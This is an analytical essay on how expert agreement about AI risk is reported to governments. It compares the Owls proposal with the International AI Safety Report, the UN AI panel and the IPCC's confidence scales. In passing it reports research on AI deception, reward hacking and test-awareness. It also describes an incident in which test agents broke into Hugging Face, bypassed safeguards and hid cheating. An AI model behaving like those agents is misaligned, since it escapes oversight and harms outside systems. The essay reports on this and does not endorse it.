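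Another complaint is that no Owl is neutral. A sociologist may dislike the drug industry, and a scientist on the committee may have friends on one side. Weinel argues that fixed criteria reduce the influence of the analyst's preferences but do not remove them. The analyst has to show, for example, that no supporting research exists, and cannot simply appeal to a tobacco company's bad motives. Others can then check the analysis. The harder problem is choosing which experts to count, since in a case like fingerprints that choice decides the answer. The Owls could publish the result for each plausible group of experts so that readers can see how much the results differ.

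The same review finds the committee exclusive and apparently elitist because it admits only two occupations. Part of the reply is that the Owls decide nothing, and that the experts whose views they report may include farmers or patients without any certificate. Collins and Evans have also since tied the skill less closely to occupation. With Caudill, they argue that trial judges can become good at recognising consensus because they meet expert witnesses from many fields over the years. They cite a study of Finnish judges who heard many cases involving contested medical evidence. If judges can learn to do it, experienced science journalists or officials at a drug regulator presumably can too, and a wider committee would be easier to defend.

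Bushanska's account sets a stricter condition that is harder to justify: the social scientists on the committee must accept elective modernism. A sociologist could know the gravitational-wave physicists as well as Collins does and still think his philosophy mistaken, and it is difficult to see why that should keep her off the committee. The requirement also makes it easier for critics to dismiss a report as the work of one school of thought.

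The most serious doubt is whether such a body can work where people distrust experts. Someone who thinks the world's AIDS researchers are part of a conspiracy will not be persuaded by learning that they agree. A government could also abolish the Owls, or fill the committee with its allies, as easily as an Australian government did with two climate bodies. Caudill describes how Australia's Labor government set up a Climate Commission in 2011 and a Climate Change Authority in 2012 to give independent advice. In 2013 a new government abolished the commission and appointed people who favoured inaction to the authority.

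Collins and Evans can answer that courts, the press and the opposition could use a published report from the Owls against a government that misdescribes the evidence. They think this works only if enough citizens understand why independent experts should be able to inconvenience a government, and that schools and public life have to teach it. The answer is reasonable for a country whose other institutions still function. South Africa was such a country, and its courts eventually overruled the government.

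The case for the Owls is that outsiders are bad at judging what experts agree on. If so, a suspicious citizen cannot check the Owls' report either, and has to trust a second set of experts about the first. The proposal does not resolve this problem. Publishing the evidence for each finding would help, since a reader can follow the story of Weber's two papers and the conference talk without knowing any physics. But it would help journalists and judges more than it would help people who have already stopped listening to experts.

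## How the International AI Safety Report is written and how far it does the Owls' job

The International AI Safety Report is probably the nearest thing to an Owl report on AI. In it, a large group of researchers summarises for governments what scientists know about AI's capabilities and risks. Under its published rules, contributors must state where experts agree and disagree, and must not recommend policies. Collins and Evans wanted both from the Owls. But the rules include no method for finding out how far experts agree.

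### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The government then renamed the report the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety and announced an international panel to advise Bengio.

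The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024, in time for a second summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts had produced them in about six months. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, with 96 contributors. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and describes what such AI can do, what risks come with it, and which techniques reduce those risks.

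The writers decided that one report a year was too few for a field that can change within months. In October 2025 they issued a shorter Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on capabilities and what they imply for risk. They added another in November, on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had over 100 contributors and came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

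That edition still seems to be the latest. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard from around September 2026, covers the edition's release at Daystar University and mentions no later one.

### Who writes it and who has the last word

The rules for the interim report and the first full edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. Under these rules, the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on the report's scope, the composition of the writing group and the content, down to the wording.

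The contributors describe the arrangement a little differently, stating in every edition that the independent experts, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content. Both descriptions can be true, since the writers are independent of governments and the chair settles what they cannot agree on. Bengio has said it mattered to him that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

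The writing team for the 2026 edition has over 30 members from universities, research institutes and policy organisations. They send early drafts to specialists on each subject. They then send a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, who are prominent researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers and the chair then adopt the comments they think appropriate.

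Governments choose the panel's members, some of whom are officials. In January 2025 the panel included people from Singapore's media regulator, Türkiye's industry ministry and the United States Department of Commerce, as well as university scientists and someone from the Sony Group. The United States is not on the 2026 list of countries. Since at least the November 2025 Key Update, the contributors' page has stated that the panel gives only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. A government can therefore comment through its nominee but cannot veto a sentence.

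Companies had no part in the interim report because Bengio wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, noting that they had driven most of the recent advances and had published research on risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first full edition, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026. On Collins and Evans's view of expertise, the invitation was right, because people who build the most advanced models have contributory expertise that few outsiders can match. They also have the most to gain from reassuring findings, so it makes sense to let them comment on the report but not write it. It is hard to know how much their comments changed the report. AI Forum New Zealand, a civil society reviewer, says that it was one of 80 organisations invited to contribute to the first full edition and that it set up a special sub-committee because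 the process was confidential. The acknowledgements in that edition list a little over 30 organisations.

Two secretariats handle the report's administration, one in the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and one at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The UK government (2025) has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing a secretariat until they find the report a permanent international home.

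Each edition has a closing date for evidence, and important results can appear soon after it. The first edition's writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a signed note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. A committee of Owls reporting at the start of that December might well have found broad agreement that the test was out of reach. Its report would have described expert opinion accurately but would have been of little use within weeks. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025.

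The writers mostly keep to the ban on policy recommendations. In the conclusion of the interim report, however, they argue that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. In 2026 they call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". Few people would object to these suggestions, but spending on AI risk leaves less money for other things, and Collins and Evans assign that choice to the political phase.

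### What happens when contributors disagree

Under the 2024 procedures, the writers should state clearly where expert consensus exists, acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively.

Under the other rule, the chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus on the text, and the chair decides if they fail. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's summary of the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), includes this option, which officials kept when they updated the page in July 2025.

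The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views", where panel members could record disagreement. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland did. He thought the tone was too negative, and that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

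Neither of Seoighe's comments disputes a factual claim about AI. The first is an argument about how politicians will react, which is awkward to bring into a technical phase. But it isn't quite what Collins and Evans mean by extrinsic politics, because he did not ask anyone to change a finding to make it more welcome. If the wording did suggest that nothing could help, it misdescribed the evidence, and correcting it was a technical matter. His second comment is about which questions the writers should have asked, which anyone may contest.

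The 2025 and 2026 editions have no "Differing views" section in their lists of contents, so a minister who opens either one has no obvious place to look for dissent. Panel members may still have disagreed, since they could choose to dissent in a footnote instead.

A larger gap is that only panel members have a right to record a differing view. The writers and senior advisers, who include most of the people doing research on the disputed questions, are credited as contributors but have no such right. In the first two reports they state that they continue to differ on several questions, "minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways of reducing risk, but they do not list the questions or say who takes which side. The standard disclaimer obscures their opinions further. The report is a synthesis of research, and nobody has to stand behind any sentence in it, because the 2024 and 2025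 disclaimers say that it does not represent the views of the chair, the governments or any particular contributor (in 2026, that it does not "necessarily" do so).

### The evidence dilemma and the narrower scope

The writers justify their work by what they call the evidence dilemma. MLex's *Experts produce first global synthesis of safety implications of general-purpose AI* (2025) noted that the first full edition already used the term. AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. Governments that act before the evidence arrives may lock in ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

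The "evidence dilemma" describes what politicians risk when they set Weinel's cut-off point, the certainty they demand of experts, too low or too high. The International AI Safety Report does not say which mistake would be worse, rightly, because the answer depends on what a society values. But the word "dilemma" makes the choice look starker than it is. For example, the report describes incident reporting, a risk management practice in which companies tell an authority when something goes wrong. A minister who makes it compulsory acts early and also gets evidence sooner. If the measure proves useless, dropping it does little harm.

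In 2026 the writers narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. None of these has its own section in the 2026 edition. It keeps criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control and the labour market, and adds a section on human autonomy. Bengio says the report was narrowed because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report will complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

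The decision followed what Bengio calls extensive consultation, and the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley had already stressed risks at the frontier. But it is a decision about which questions experts should answer, and Weinel assigns such decisions to the political phase, whereas the report's procedures let the chair set its scope. The change also goes against what Seoighe, the only recorded dissenter, had asked for two years earlier. A government that relied on this report alone would learn much less about discrimination than it did in 2025, because the scope had changed and not because the experts had become less worried about it.

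The narrower scope also makes the state of expert opinion matter more. The writers say they chose emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited. For some of these risks, the only evidence comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. When the research can't settle a question, a minister will naturally ask what the people who work on it believe, and how many of them believe it.

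### Three accounts of disagreement

Readers can easily check the text to see whether the writers follow the principle of saying where and why experts disagree. Loss of control, the labour market and the progress of AI up to 2030 are good topics to check, because experts are known to disagree about all three.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The summary of the interim report describes the likelihood of this and other future risks as "debated among researchers". It explains that researchers often disagree because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well that will work, and how fast capabilities will advance.

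This explains the disagreement well, but a minister couldn't learn from it whether those who think loss of control likely are a tenth of the field or half of it, or whether they are the people who study the question. It does show that some of the disagreement has little to do with the technology. Two researchers could agree on everything about how AI systems behave and still give different probabilities, because one of them trusts governments to step in. An Owl who knew this would ask both of them a conditional question, such as how likely loss of control would be if nobody introduced new safeguards.

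In its passage on loss of control, the executive summary of the 2026 edition no longer mentions the researchers or their debate. It states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. This doesn't show that the experts had reached agreement in the meantime, because the 2024 summary described a dispute over the future and the 2026 summary makes a claim about the present. The summary doesn't make clear whether nearly all the relevant experts accepted that claim at the end of 2025 or whether it was the writers' own reading of the evidence.

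*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, is more guarded about the same point. Its contributors describe the test results as early evidence about particular component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. But they also report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. They do not say how much of the scientific community has these fears.

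A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), is much more exact about the evidence. It scores existing studies by whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, covers the whole of the property in question, and gives results that would hold outside the laboratory. The reviewers combine the scores into a judgement of plausibility. They find emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. The evidence on situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances, remains highly contested. They call the overall plausibility weak, but they attribute this to immature testing methods and warn against reading it as a sign that the risk is low.

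The finding on situational awareness seems to conflict with the 2026 executive summary, where Bengio and his co-writers say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The reviewers may not be contradicting them, since this ability is only one part of situational awareness. But the summary doesn't mention that other researchers might dispute the tests behind such a statement.

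The 2026 International AI Safety Report does say who disagrees about AI's effect on the labour market. It reports that economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The report also cites early evidence that shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

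This is clearer than the passages on loss of control, but the two camps might not be opposed. One group thinks new jobs will probably make up for the old ones, and the other says a large fall in employment is possible if automation spreads far enough. An economist could consistently hold both views. As Evans pointed out about chemicals and disease, the amount of agreement depends on how the claim is worded. To find out whether economists are divided here, someone would have to ask them all about the same claim, with a date and a size attached. The passage also gives no numbers for either group, and doesn't say whether the optimists are confident or only lean slightly that way.

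The section on capabilities by 2030 is much longer and uses a wider range of methods. It opens with the familiar pattern, in which some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to limit progress, and others expect progress to accelerate as AI systems speed up AI research. The report then borrows four scenarios from the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy. In one, progress stalls and the systems of 2030 still need a lot of human help. In the others, it slows, continues, or accelerates until AI systems match human remote workers on cognitive tasks. Each scenario has a historical parallel, such as aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960, or DNA sequencing, whose cost and speed improved faster than exponentially.

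The International AI Safety Report concludes that all four scenarios are plausible but gives no probabilities, so "plausible" could mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance. Someone planning a training programme for the unemployed would want to know how likely each scenario is.

Elsewhere in the section, the International AI Safety Report does take a position, judging that energy shortages will probably not stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade, and that chip production is unlikely to do so if investment continues. A few pages earlier, though, it reports that some experts expect energy, among other things, to limit progress. The two statements can be reconciled, partly because some of the disagreement concerns the years after 2030 and partly because a project can run into other limits. But readers have to work this out themselves, and they cannot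 learn whether the experts who worry about energy accept the argument.

The writers come closest to measuring opinion in the same section, where they cite a pilot study of the chance that AI progress over a few years would compress six years of advances into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record at prediction, gave 8 percent. A minister can see from this who disagrees and by how much. The writers are less careful in the next sentence, where they report that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under a further assumption without specifying which forecasters. They must mean the generalists, since the specialists were already at 20 percent. The passage doesn't give the number of people who answered or how much their answers varied. But a reader learns more about the state of opinion from even this short report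 of a survey than from sentences about what some experts think and others doubt.

The International AI Safety Report uses "experts" loosely throughout. In one section of the 2026 edition, the word covers people who forecast AI progress for a living, people who study it in other ways, and researchers who build the systems. The report also uses "consensus" in more than one sense. For instance, it says there is little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is, but the main reason it gives is that victims seldom report it. Nobody knows the answer, so the problem calls for better data collection rather than an Owl, which is needed when schools of thought have rival answers.

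### How close this comes to the Owls

Collins and Evans proposed the Owls six years before the Bletchley summit, so they did not have the International AI Safety Report in mind. The Owls and the report were also designed for different purposes, so it would be unfair to blame Bengio's team for not doing the Owls' job. But governments treat the report as their best account of what experts think about AI, and the comparison is useful for asking whether it can serve that purpose.

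The contributors to the International AI Safety Report are almost the reverse of the people Collins and Evans wanted, who would understand scientists without having a stake in the dispute. Most are working researchers, whom Collins and Evans call eagles, describing a field in which many of them have published and taken positions. Some social scientists take part, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, both senior advisers. But the procedures call for a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise, with no mention of skill in judging how far other experts agree.

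Collins and Evans distrust scientists in this role, but a hundred contributors with different views probably correct one another better than a single adviser would. The contributors are also well placed to hear of a change of opinion before anyone publishes it, an advantage the congressional aide in the gravitational-wave case lacked. The weakness is that so much depends on the chair, who picks the writers, decides on the wording and has strong views of his own on AI. His appointment and powers are public, though, whereas Bushanska's summary of the Owls gives no rule for appointing anyone.

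An Owl also studies the experts, whereas the report's writers study the research literature. Their stated objective is to synthesise scientific publications and assess the scientific basis of current discussions. The principles include a duty to report consensus, but the procedures do not provide for a survey, interviews, or any way of deciding whose opinion counts, so the writers have to infer the state of opinion from what they have read and the people they know. When Bengio promised improvements in 2024, he wanted the next report to be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are. That would help readers judge the strength of the evidence, but not how far experts agree.

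One could defend this choice on the grounds that a government with competent scientists of its own may get more from a good summary of the evidence than from a count of opinions, since it can judge the reasons for itself. Counting also risks giving weight to fashionable views. These are good reasons not to replace the report with a poll, but weaker reasons to leave opinion unmeasured on questions that the writers admit the evidence can't settle. On those questions they report opinions anyway, and a phrase like "some experts" is a very imprecise count.

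Politicians therefore also receive something different from the report than they would from the Owls. The International AI Safety Report gives them a long, careful account of research that marks gaps in the evidence section by section but describes disagreement in general phrases. For the labour market, an Owl would have named the group consulted (say, economists who publish on automation), put one claim with a date attached to them, and reported how many accepted it, how sure they were, and whether those who rejected it shared a reason. This would take perhaps a paragraph. Doing it for every claim in the report would be far too much work, but a dozen important claims would be manageable.

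The two bodies are most alike in stopping short of policy, although the report's handover to governments mixes expert and political roles more than the Owls' would. Ministers of the host governments write openly political forewords to it. In the first full edition, the British and French ministers say that people will not adopt AI unless it is safe, and in 2026 India's minister calls responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power essential. The advisory panel's members, who comment on the draft for their governments, will also share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel.

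The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that officials updated in June 2026, names the country's panel member and notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. An interview in Silicon Republic, *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks*, separates the report from opinion less clearly. Seoighe, who was by then explaining the 2025 edition to the public, passed on a researcher's view that AI is still at the stage of the Wright brothers and there is time to regulate it. The researcher was apparently Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers. The opinion is reasonable and Seoighe attributed it properly, but people could easily take it for a finding of the report, which is supposed to contain no opinion on regulation.

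The handover also has to work when a politician wants to misuse the advice. Voters can hold a minister to the minimal default position only if they have a clear description of what the experts think. A minister could cite the 2024 report to argue that scientists are hopelessly divided over whether humans could lose control of AI, so there is no reason to do anything. Her opponent could cite the 2026 report to reply that scientists agree there is no danger at present. Neither would be inventing anything, and a journalist who had read both reports in full would struggle to say which politician had described expert opinion more fairly.

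## The UN scientific panel on AI and the climate panel it is compared with

Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations panel that he expects the International AI Safety Report to complement. On paper, the panel's task is very close to the Owls'. Its members describe their mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements" for governments, without prescribing policy. Their first report documents consensus much better than disagreement. Commentators often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has far better terms for describing the state of expert opinion but gives governments much more influence over the text.

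### How the General Assembly chose forty experts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The resolution asks for an annual report and allows shorter thematic briefs. It also confines the panel to non-military AI, so the members leave out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks. They state this restriction in their report. By Weinel's account of the two phases, politicians are entitled to choose the questions.

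After an open call for candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed forty names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, had already written that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the panel's role. The panel nonetheless has two American members, along with two Chinese and two German members. The other 34 each come from a different country.

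Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but they can still have outside interests. Joëlle Barral, for example, is an executive at Google DeepMind, whose models the panel has to assess. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, admits company employees only as reviewers. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. Such ties are a good reason to check the panel's findings, but they don't show that any finding is wrong.

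The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN member states. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The panel's members have offered to take on new tasks that the states set them. This arrangement follows almost exactly Weinel's sequence of questions, answers and decisions.

Bengio defended the arrangement when he introduced the preliminary report to journalists. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences and warned that mixing them distorts the truth. He mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it advised a clean separation. Bengio relies on the old distinction between facts and values, which Collins and Evans gave up, but it leads him to much the same working rule as theirs.

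### What the preliminary report contains

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, told the briefing that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The United Nations (2026) plans a first comprehensive report for 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) arranges its findings in seven domains:

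- the science of AI and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This is much broader than the 2026 International AI Safety Report and includes several subjects that Bengio's other team had dropped, such as discrimination and the environment.

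The main finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and some models may recognise when they are being tested. The members find no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions, and they report growing evidence of agents failing to do so.

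They also find that a few companies and countries control the technology. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025.

The benefits depend on how people use the technology. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised mathematics practice scores by 48 percent, and a tutoring version that gave hints raised them by 127 percent. But in a later assessment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had no AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

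The members mark certainty with everyday wording, such as "may", "reportedly" or "some forecasters expect", and do not define a scale, so a reader can't tell whether one "may" is stronger than another. Some of the boldest claims have no qualifier. In the chapter on the science of AI, the members write that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". They then outline what to expect in the short, medium and long term, and none of these outlines describes a plateau. At the briefing, Bengio said that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about future progress. He also said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he knew of no evidence for it. The report does not mention these researchers.

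The most useful part for a politician is a list of seven areas in which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include whether productivity gains in single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy, how AI affects the labour market, and how far it helps private groups to cause a pandemic. If a minister claimed that scientists had settled any of these questions, a journalist could use the list to show that the minister was misdescribing their advice. Most of the entries, though, describe missing data or poor understanding, and they seldom record which experts hold which view.

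Economics is the exception. The members report forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines did nearly all the work. They also cite a large study that asked economists and others for forecasts, with and without the assumption that AI advances quickly. The median economist expected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year by 2030, or about 2 percent if AI advances quickly. The main text mislabels the first figure as AI's own contribution to productivity, but a footnote correctly gives it as total growth. According to the same footnote, the vast majority of the disagreement about the economy would remain even if the respondents agreed on how fast AI will advance.

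This is what one would want from an Owl. Bengio told the journalists that economists who reach different conclusions typically do so because they have different pictures of where AI is going. The study in his own panel's report suggests that this explains only a small part of their disagreement. He was speaking off the cuff, and his explanation sounds plausible. Plausible explanations can be wrong, which is why Collins and Evans want somebody to study what experts think instead of asking an eminent scientist.

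### What agreement among forty people shows

The National reports that Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. In the United Nations transcript, she said that getting forty scientists to agree moves a text towards the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She described what remained as "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

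The members' own disclaimer is weaker. They write that "no member is expected to endorse every single point" and that their agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". No section records dissent, so a reader can't tell whether forty members or twenty-five supported a given sentence.

The panel's forty members are not the relevant experts on most of the questions. They include physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a journalist, and together they cover seven domains. Probably very few belong to the core set on biological weapons. Their agreement on that subject is mostly among well-informed outsiders, who, as Collins and Evans found, tend to be more certain than the specialists.

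Suppose that fifteen members think people will probably lose control of some AI system within ten years, fifteen think this very unlikely, and ten have no opinion. Under Ressa's rule, neither forecast would appear in the report. The members could still agree that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and the report does contain a sentence like that. The sentence is true and useful, but it omits the even split, which would matter a great deal to a minister, and each side's reasons.

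The rule keeps out both alarming and reassuring claims that some members reject. If a third of the panel believed that progress was about to stall, the report would omit their view and be more worrying than the panel's average opinion. Ressa's description of the result as a floor of concern is right only if most of what the members left out was more alarming than what they kept.

Seeking consensus does not by itself lead to any of this. Forty people who disagree about a forecast can easily agree that they disagree, and on how many take each side. The members do something like this once, in a passage on elections, where they write that some experts attribute recent events to AI-enabled interference and others contest it. They could have reported other disputes this way, ideally with the number of experts on each side.

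The rule also fails to keep out policy, because forty people can agree on what should be done as well as on what is true. In its chapter on human rights, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls for a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, and says this is the most urgent change required in governance. In another chapter, it describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between companies, governments and scientists. Both may be good ideas, but they are recommendations, and in the second a UN body is recommending a UN-based platform.

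Governments should also be careful not to treat agreement between the panel and the International AI Safety Report as agreement between independent sources. Bengio leads both, at least four other panel members contributed to the report's 2025 edition, and the panel cites the 2026 edition for several central points, including the evidence dilemma.

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. During a test, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel found that the agents had bypassed safeguards, gained unauthorised access to the internet and concealed attempts to cheat. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's conclusion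 that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unraveling". The agents' actions are documented, but this conclusion is a much larger claim about traditional safeguards in general.

Bengio drew this distinction himself on the same day. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, he separates what scientists know about AI risks from what they have "plausibly extrapolated", which he says experts still disagree about. The panel would help its readers by labelling individual sentences as extrapolated where that applies. The IPCC has done something similar for years.

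### How the climate panel grades its findings

The UN set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors for their expertise, while also seeking a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and ways of limiting climate change. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts. Bommasani stresses that the authors reach agreement by argument and don't vote. If they can't agree, they may describe the rival interpretations.

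In guidance from 2010, the IPCC asks its authors to rate the evidence for each important finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also put a probability on an outcome, they use words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent.

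Rating evidence and agreement separately is better than using a single scale because one can be high while the other is low. If evidence is robust but agreement is low, researchers have done many good studies and still interpret them differently. If agreement is high but evidence is limited, a minister might reasonably wonder whether the experts have all made the same assumption. Neither a phrase such as "some experts believe" nor a confidence rating alone shows which of these is the case, so a report is most helpful when it gives both ratings along with the combined one.

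Compared with the Owls, the climate panel is weaker in that its authors grade their own field. They judge agreement from the literature and from discussion with one another, not from a survey, so they may give too little weight to a school of thought with no author on the team. But the terms are public, and a critic can dispute a rating of "high agreement" by pointing to the people who disagree, which isn't possible when a report says only "may".

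The climate panel's confidence terms would work for AI as well. Many forecasts would be rated low confidence because the evidence is thin and people disagree. Those ratings would be fair, and they would help keep readers from giving the forecasts the same authority as well-established findings in the same report.

### Where governments edit the text

Governments help decide what an IPCC report covers, which is a proper job for the political phase. The phases mix at the end, when government delegates go through the authors' short Summary for Policymakers line by line. According to Bommasani, scientists can veto any change that misstates the consensus. The delegates don't edit the long underlying chapters this way.

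The scientists' veto stops false sentences but does little to prevent deletions. In 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on limiting climate change. The figures stayed in the full report, and nothing left in the summary was untrue. But politicians who read only the summary, as most do, lost information because some governments found it awkward. This is extrinsic politics, which the veto was not designed to prevent.

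Approval also has a large advantage, because a government that has accepted every line of a summary can't easily claim afterwards that the science is in doubt. According to research Bommasani cites, the approved text has a "perceived binding force" because states are not supposed to renegotiate it in climate talks. Approval is a practical way to enforce the minimal default position, since the politicians' own delegates have already agreed to a description of what the experts think.

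Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The AI panel has chosen freedom, in that its members had full discretion over the text and no government approved it. This separates the technical and political phases more cleanly, but no state has committed itself to any of the findings, and one that voted against the panel's membership can ignore them with little consequence. States could get some of the benefit of approval without editing the text by replying in writing to say which findings they dispute and why.

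### Whether consensus makes the estimates cautious

Bommasani admires the IPCC but repeats the criticism that authors who need consensus tend to concentrate on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because these are the easiest to agree on, and may leave out or play down the extremes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Sea level is the usual example. In 2007, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the figures left out any future speeding up of ice flow, which the IPCC did not think it understood well enough to estimate. The report stated this omission, but a hurried planner could still have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case and been badly misled. The 2021 assessment handled the same uncertainty by giving a likely range and adding, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled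 out if emissions were very high.

The criticism is right that consensus can produce too narrow a range, but the second report shows that it doesn't have to. The authors in 2021 only had to agree that they couldn't exclude two metres, not that it was probable. The earlier range was too narrow because the headline figures covered only what the authors could quantify.

An AI panel that adopted the 2021 approach could report the possibility of a catastrophe and of a long plateau, each with its grade, even if many members thought either one very unlikely. Readers would then know that opinions on the panel extended beyond the agreed middle.

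### The EU panel and its alerts

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also sets up a scientific panel, but its role is to help the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of companies that provide AI, a condition Barral would not meet.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The Commission may then demand information from the company and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

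This arrangement respects the two phases quite well. Lawmakers decided in advance which findings would matter, the experts judge whether a model fits, and the Commission decides what to do. However, it does not show how far the experts agree. An alert must give the facts and reasons behind it, but the Act does not require the panel to say how many members disagreed.

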